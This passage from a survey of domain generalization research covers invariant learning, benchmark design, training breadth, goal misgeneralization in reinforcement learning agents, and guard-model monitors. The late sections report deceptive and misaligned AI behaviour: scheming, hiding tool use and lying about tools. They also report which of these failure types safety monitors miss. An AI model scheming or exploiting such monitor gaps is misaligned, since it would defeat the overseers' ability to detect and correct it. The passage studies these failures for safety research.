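IRM's deficit behind pooling shrinks from 2.1 points to 0.2, so pretraining with labels may have put it at a disadvantage. CORAL's lead grows to 2.1 points with the ResNet-50 and almost vanishes with the vision transformer, a more recent type of network. SWAD comes first in all three columns. It averages the network's weights over many training steps to find a solution whose error barely changes when the weights do. It requires no environment labels, so it is an improved way to train on pooled data.

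Another explanation, from Zhu and colleagues, is that the standard image benchmarks mostly involve covariate shift. A single classifier could in principle label photographs, paintings and sketches correctly, and pooling can find it if the data are good enough. This fits Ahuja and colleagues' theorem that IRM and pooling yield the same predictor under covariate shift.

Zhu and colleagues prove that under covariate shift, even telling the model which environment an input comes from cannot lower the best achievable error. It can still help a model that is too simple to represent the right rule. Suppose that inputs in one environment lie between 0 and 2 and the label changes at 1, while inputs in the other lie between 4 and 6 and the label changes at 5. A classifier with a single threshold has to get half of one environment wrong, but it makes no errors if its threshold can depend on the environment.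 A more flexible classifier can make no errors without being told the environment, because the input already reveals it. Their experiment on PACS roughly follows this pattern. Adding a description of the image's style raised accuracy from 95.0% to 95.4% with a small version of the image model CLIP, while a large version scored 98.6% with or without the description.

If new environments come from the same source as the training ones and data are unlimited, pooling finds the predictor with the lowest average error among all those that use only the input, so IRM, CORAL and the other methods that predict from the input alone cannot beat its average error. They can do better only when data are limited, when the new environment comes from a different source, or when the developer cares more about worst-case error than average error.

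A benchmark can also fail to penalize spurious correlations, as Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025) argue in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?* "Accuracy on the line" means that models with higher accuracy in the training environments also have higher accuracy in the test environment. When this holds, a model that exploits a spurious correlation to do better in training may also do better in the test environment.

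Colored MNIST illustrates the problem. The best classifier that ignores colour is right 75% of the time, and one that uses only colour is right as often as colour agrees with the label. Suppose colour agrees with the label 80% and 90% of the time in the training environments and 78% of the time in the test environment. The correlation has weakened, but the colour classifier is still more accurate, so a researcher would wrongly conclude that relying on colour is harmless. To reveal the problem, the test environment needs agreement below 75%, so that the colour classifier does worse than the one that ignores colour.

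This criticism weakens the evidence against IRM but doesn't support IRM. Terra Incognita is probably the DomainBed data set closest to the example of cows on grass, since it shows animals against backgrounds that change with the location. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings using the training environments, IRM scored 0.7 points higher than pooling on this data set, a difference within random variation. With oracle selection, IRM scored 1.8 points lower.

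### Telling the model about the environment

If the relation between input and label changes with the environment, a model may do better by using information about the environment than by looking for features that work everywhere, as IRM does. Zhu and colleagues give their model a description of the environment along with each input, both in training and in use. Their method resembles the 2011 method of Blanchard and colleagues, which used a patient's whole blood sample to classify each cell.

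On the sentiment data, pooling scored 49.1%, while a model given the rater's demographic profile along with the sentence scored 90.5%. Group DRO (49.1%), CORAL (48.4%) and IRM (48.1%) did no better than pooling, which is unsurprising, since they too predict from the sentence alone.

However, the model was probably tested on raters it had already seen in training, in which case the 90.5% does not measure performance in unseen environments. The training data contain labels from 1,481 raters and the test data from 878. *You Are What You Annotate* (Deng, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) uses the same data set with its original split and gives 1,481 as the total number of raters. If Zhu and colleagues kept that split, as their matching figures suggest, everyone in the test data also appeared in training. The profile has twelve entries, including age, income, region, education and politics, so it may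 often be enough to identify one person. The model could then have learned individual habits instead of anything about demographic groups.

In another experiment consistent with this, Zhu and colleagues froze the language model and trained only a small classifier on top of it. With a linear classifier, which can only add the profile's influence to the sentence's, the profile raised accuracy from 45.9% to 46.4%. With a small neural network, which can learn how particular profiles combine with particular sentences, it raised accuracy from 55.1% to 78.5%. The linear classifier could also learn general tendencies, such as older raters giving higher scores, so these seem to explain little of the gain.

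Deng and colleagues tested a different method on new raters. They gave each rater a learned vector and added a second vector that summarized the labels the rater had given to other sentences. Together, the two vectors raised accuracy from 47.1% to 64.6% for raters seen in training but lowered it from 43.9% to 37.9% for new raters. A demographic profile might work better for new raters because, unlike a learned vector, it is available for them, but Zhu and colleagues do not report testing this.

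The Amazon reviews test did use new people, since none of the 1,334 reviewers in the test data had appeared in training. Along with each review, the model received 20 others by the same person, without their star ratings. It beat pooling by 1.2 points in average accuracy and by 1.3 points (56.4% against 55.1%) at the tenth percentile of reviewers. Average accuracy for pooling varied by about 1.1 points between runs, so the gain is uncertain.

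## Does adding more distributions to the training data help on unseen ones?

Adding an environment to the training data usually makes a model better in that environment. It helps much less in environments that are still missing, unless the new data break a correlation that the model was relying on. These effects are easy to confuse because a large data set may already contain the conditions that researchers think are new. Deep Speech 2 was trained on accented and noisy speech before its developers tested it on both, and image models trained on web data have the same problem.

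### Photographs and renditions

CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, learns to match images with their captions. It recognizes sketches and paintings much better than earlier models trained mainly on photographs. Web collections as large as its training set contain millions of sketches and paintings, so CLIP may have learned from similar images. Researchers had often taken its success as evidence that its huge and varied training set taught it to handle unfamiliar kinds of image. *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization* (Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann et al., 2024) measured how much of that success depends on having sketches and paintings in the training data.

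They hand-labelled 19,000 images from a web collection as natural (mostly photographs), renditions (sketches, paintings and other images with simplified textures) or ambiguous. They used most of these labels to train classifiers to sort the full collection of 200 million images. They set the thresholds strictly enough that about 98% of the images assigned to each class belonged there, which left 57 million natural images and 16 million renditions. They also cleaned the test sets, several of which mixed natural images with renditions.

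They then trained CLIP from scratch on natural images alone and compared it with CLIP trained on an equally large random sample of the whole collection, in which roughly 8% to 14% of the images were renditions. On the cleaned natural test sets, the model trained only on natural images was about as accurate as the other model or more accurate. On most rendition test sets, it was only about 40% as accurate. These relative accuracies barely changed as the training sets grew from 4 million to 57 million images. The table gives average accuracy on the cleaned test sets for models trained on 57 million images.

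| Training images | Natural test images | Renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Natural only | 39.7% | 17.8% |
| Random sample of the collection | 37.0% | 39.6% |
| Natural, with 13 million replaced by renditions | 39.0% | 40.8% |
| Natural, with 16 million replaced by renditions | 38.6% | 42.1% |

The last two rows are the cleaner comparison, because the random sample differs from the natural set in other ways, such as including many ambiguous images. Replacing 13 million natural images with renditions more than doubled accuracy on renditions and lowered accuracy on natural images by less than one point. The 57 million natural images must have varied widely in subject, place and lighting, but this variety did not make up for the lack of renditions.

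The 17.8% accuracy suggests some transfer, since it is far above chance on tests with hundreds of classes, although a few renditions probably slipped through the filter. When Mayilvahanan and colleagues added renditions to natural sets of different sizes, the models trained on more natural images also needed far fewer renditions to reach a given accuracy. Plentiful data from old environments can therefore reduce how much data a developer needs from a new one, even if it can't replace that data entirely.

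The experiment also shows how hard it is to make an environment truly unseen. In an earlier study, some of the same researchers removed training images that closely resembled the test images, and CLIP still did well. Using their new classifiers, the researchers found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions, so the training data still contained images in the same style as the test images.

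It is less clear what mixture works best. For a fixed total size, the study's text gives the best ratio of renditions to natural images as 1:3 to 1:1, but a figure caption gives 1:1 to 3:1. Equal shares fit both ranges, provided the developer cares equally about the two kinds of image. Mixing can also reduce robustness. Nguyen, Ilharco and colleagues (2022), in *Quality Not Quantity*, found that CLIP trained on two web collections was less robust to each shift than CLIP trained on the better collection alone, even when the mixture was twice as large. They measured robustness relative to accuracy on ordinary photographs, so the larger mixture could still have had higher accuracy overall. No single collection was best for every shift, so a developer who does not know what shift to expect still has a reason to mix.

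### How many environments, and how different?

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, give a theoretical answer to the question of number. They assume that training and test environments come from a common source, and that at least one available classifier has an error safely below some threshold $\tau$ in all of them. The developer draws $n$ environments and picks the classifier whose error in the worst of them is lowest, which is also the aim of group DRO. With probability at least $1-\delta$, the share of new environments in which this classifier's error exceeds $\tau$ is then at most a constant times

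$$\frac{d\,\log^2 n + \log(1/\delta)}{n}.$$

Here $d$ is the "domain shattering dimension", the largest number of environments in which the available classifiers can produce every possible pattern of success and failure. A classifier succeeds in an environment if its error there is below $\tau-\alpha$, for a chosen margin $\alpha$, and fails if its error is above $\tau$. Three hospitals, for example, have eight possible patterns, such as success in all three or only in the first. If each of the eight is produced by some classifier, $d$ is at least 3. When $d$ is large, success in the training hospitals is little evidence of success in the next one. If the environments are all sufficiently similar, $d$ is 1 and a few training environments are enough.

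Halving the share of new environments where the classifier fails thus takes roughly twice as many training environments. A lower bound shows that no method can do much better in general. Dwork and colleagues also prove that $d$ is at most the VC dimension, a standard measure of how flexible a class of classifiers is, times a factor that depends on the margin. So $d$ is finite for any class with a finite VC dimension, but for a large neural network the bound is far too big to be a practical target.

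Pooling has no such guarantee, because it selects for low average error. In a simple example from the same paper, it selects a classifier with no errors in half of the environments and an error of 0.5 in the rest, rather than one with an error of 0.3 everywhere. Adding more environments from the same source does not change the result. Even the worst-case method's guarantee applies only to new environments from the same source as the training environments.

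On the question of how different the environments should be, Zheng and Teng (2026), in *Distribution Shift Is Key to Learning Invariant Prediction*, argue that pooling itself approaches an invariant predictor when the training environments differ strongly. Their regression example resembles the earlier one for IRM, with one input that causes the label and another that is the label plus noise. Let $b$ be the variance of the noise in the label and $\bar c$ the variance of the extra noise in the second input, averaged over equally large environments. Pooling then gives this spurious input a weight of

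$$\frac{b}{b+\bar c}.$$

Zheng and Teng set $b=1$ and compared three environments, whose extra noise has variances of 1, 2 and 3, to thirty environments, whose variances run from 1 to 30. By this formula, the weight falls from 0.33 with three environments to 0.06 with thirty, close to the invariant predictor's weight of zero.

However, the formula depends only on the average noise. A single environment with a noise variance of 15.5 would also give 0.06, so the improvement comes from making the spurious input less reliable and doesn't require differences between environments. Such differences can even make things worse. In the IRM example, the environments differ in the noise of the label itself, and adding the second, noisier environment raises the spurious input's weight from 10/11 to 15/16.

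Zheng and Teng's experiment on Colored MNIST has the same ambiguity. They report that performance rises with the degree of shift between training environments. In the more varied pair of environments, colour agrees with the label 90% and 50% of the time. That averages 70%, which makes colour a worse cue than shape (75%). In the original, less varied pair, colour averages 85% and is the better cue. They also offer general theorems, but state them for any estimator. That would include one that ignores the training data, so the theorems cannot be right as stated.

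This work does support the earlier point about cows on beaches, that pooling helps when the added environments weaken a spurious correlation in the merged data. Adding environments that differ greatly in other ways may do nothing.

### Agents that learn the wrong goal

Reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to obtain reward, provides a clear example of training data that varies in the wrong way. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch et al., 2021) trained agents on CoinRun, a video game in which the agent starts on the left of a level and has to get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The 100,000 computer-generated training levels had different layouts, but the coin was always at the right-hand end. When the researchers moved the coin to random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles competently, but it generally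 ignored the coin and ran to the end. They call this goal misgeneralization, meaning that an agent keeps its skills in a new environment but pursues a goal other than the intended one.

A later experiment, *CoinRun* (2023), shows how little the coin mattered to such an agent. The agent collected 59.13% of the randomly placed coins, while a simple program that only ran and jumped to the right collected 55.50%. The agent may have collected slightly more just because it was better at surviving.

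Langosco and colleagues then trained more agents with the coin placed at random in some of the levels. Changing just 2% of the levels this way, about 2,000 out of 100,000, made the agents much more likely to go for the coin, and changing more levels helped further. The variety in the other levels had taught the agents to handle new layouts but could not teach them to seek the coin, because running to the right earned the same reward in all of those levels.

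This is strong evidence that a small amount of data can be enough, but the test condition wasn't new, because the agents had trained on some levels with randomly placed coins. A replication in *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) comes closer to testing generalization. An agent that trained with coins spread over the rightmost 20% of each level learned to collect coins anywhere, including in positions it had never encountered. But some variation in the goal's position was not enough in a maze game where the agent had to find a piece of cheese. Langosco and colleagues placed the cheese at random within a region in the upper right corner, and the agent kept using location as a cue until that region was quite large.

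The 2% figure does not carry over to other games either. Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, 2025) built three maze games and varied the share of training levels in which the intended goal and an easier substitute require different behaviour. In two of the games, agents trained on randomly drawn levels pursued the substitute until that share reached about 10%. In the third, they stopped pursuing it at about 1%.

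Abdel Sadek and colleagues argue that an agent with the wrong goal loses reward only in these levels. If they make up 1% of training and the reward ranges from 0 to 1, the average loss is at most 0.01, and imperfect training may never remove a loss that small. The researchers therefore also tried methods that train more often on levels where the agent falls furthest short of the best achievable reward. In the game where the cheese usually lies in one corner, all of these methods produced the intended behaviour at 1%, whereas random sampling needed 10%.

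In the most complex game, one such method did worse than random sampling because it estimated the best achievable reward badly. The methods also need some informative levels to start from, or a way to create them. One version succeeded even though the original training set had no informative levels, because it could edit levels in ways that separated the two goals. To do this for most real tasks, a developer would need a simulator and a reward that is still correct in the unusual cases.

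### Training breadth in language models

In *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026) tested on a safety task whether broader training data helps. They trained guard models, classifiers that flag unsafe conversations between a user and a language model. The training set of 85,164 conversations deliberately left out seven types of failure. They set each classifier to raise false alarms on 1% of ordinary safe conversations and measured the share of unsafe conversations it caught.

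A classifier built on the language model Gemma 2 9B caught 90.8% of unsafe conversations of the familiar kind. On the seven unseen types it caught 31% on average. (The study's own average of 38.8% also counts the familiar kind.) The range was very wide:

| Unseen type of failure | Share caught |
|---|---|
| Trying to control the user | 82.7% |
| Extreme sycophancy | 49.9% |
| Jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training) | 46.3% |
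| Scheming | 37.1% |
| Hiding the use of software tools | 2.8% |
| Lying about missing or failed tools | 0.6% |
| Writing insecure code | 0.0% |

Feng and colleagues then added some of these types to the training data and tested on the others. Adding one type sometimes helped, but often because it was similar to the type being tested. For example, training on one form of deception about tools improved detection of the other. To test whether breadth itself also helps, they compared two ways of using the six types other than the one under test. First, they trained six classifiers, each with a single extra type, and counted a conversation as caught if any of the six flagged it. Second, they trained one classifier on all six types together. Similarity between types helps in both cases, so if the single classifier did better, that would mean it had learned something more from the combination.

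The single classifier was much better at detecting hidden tool use and scheming, but there was little difference on most of the other types. Feng and colleagues conclude that developers should not rely on data diversity alone. The comparison may slightly understate the benefit of broader training, because six classifiers with a false-alarm rate of 1% each can together reach 6%, so a single classifier that matches them does so with fewer false alarms. Even so, developers cannot use these results to predict which new failures a broader training set will cover.

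*Divergent Paths* (October 2026) found a similar split in a system that uses the record of an AI agent's work to predict whether its attempt will succeed. The study varied which language models and benchmarks supplied the training records. Training on records from two models instead of one raised the score on an unseen model's records from 0.795 to 0.835, on a scale where 0.5 is chance. The score for models included in training was about 0.86. On unseen benchmarks, the trained system did no better than an untrained one, however many benchmarks it had trained on. The models all attempted the same tasks, so a new model may be a fairly small change compared with a new benchmark.

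These two studies concern systems that judge behaviour. When the behaviour itself has to generalise, the content of the training data can matter more than the range of settings it covers. *SIGMA* (2026) describes training on single-turn conversations about ethical dilemmas, guided by a written specification of how the model should behave. The training included no agentic tasks, but it reduced the average rate of misaligned behaviour on an agentic test from 79.1% to 3.8%. A different set of curated safety data reduced the rate only to 27.2%. Chat training does not always transfer to agentic tasks, however. *Questionnaire Responses Do not Capture the Safety of AI Agents* (2026) cites an experiment in which standard training on human feedback made a misaligned model behave well in chat tests but not in agentic tasks.

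Safe behaviour may also need more varied training data than competence does. In *Why Does Agentic Safety Fail to Generalize Across Tasks?*, Slutzky, Slor and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model to imitate a larger "teacher" model on customer-management tasks in a simulated web browser. In one condition the teacher followed safety rules, such as warning the user about an invalid email address, and in the other it ignored them. On the training tasks, the imitation error was 16.5 with the safe teacher and 15.8 with the unsafe one. On new tasks, it rose to 25.9 with the safe teacher and 16.9 with the unsafe one.

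Slutzky and colleagues attribute the gap to safe behaviour depending on the task in a more complicated way, so that a small change in the task can require a large change in behaviour. They prove a version of this for a simple class of control problems. In a simulation of a drone that had to avoid forbidden regions, the error on new targets was almost six times as high with the safe teacher as with the unsafe one. If they are right, a set of training tasks broad enough to make an agent competent at new tasks may not be broad enough to make it safe at them.
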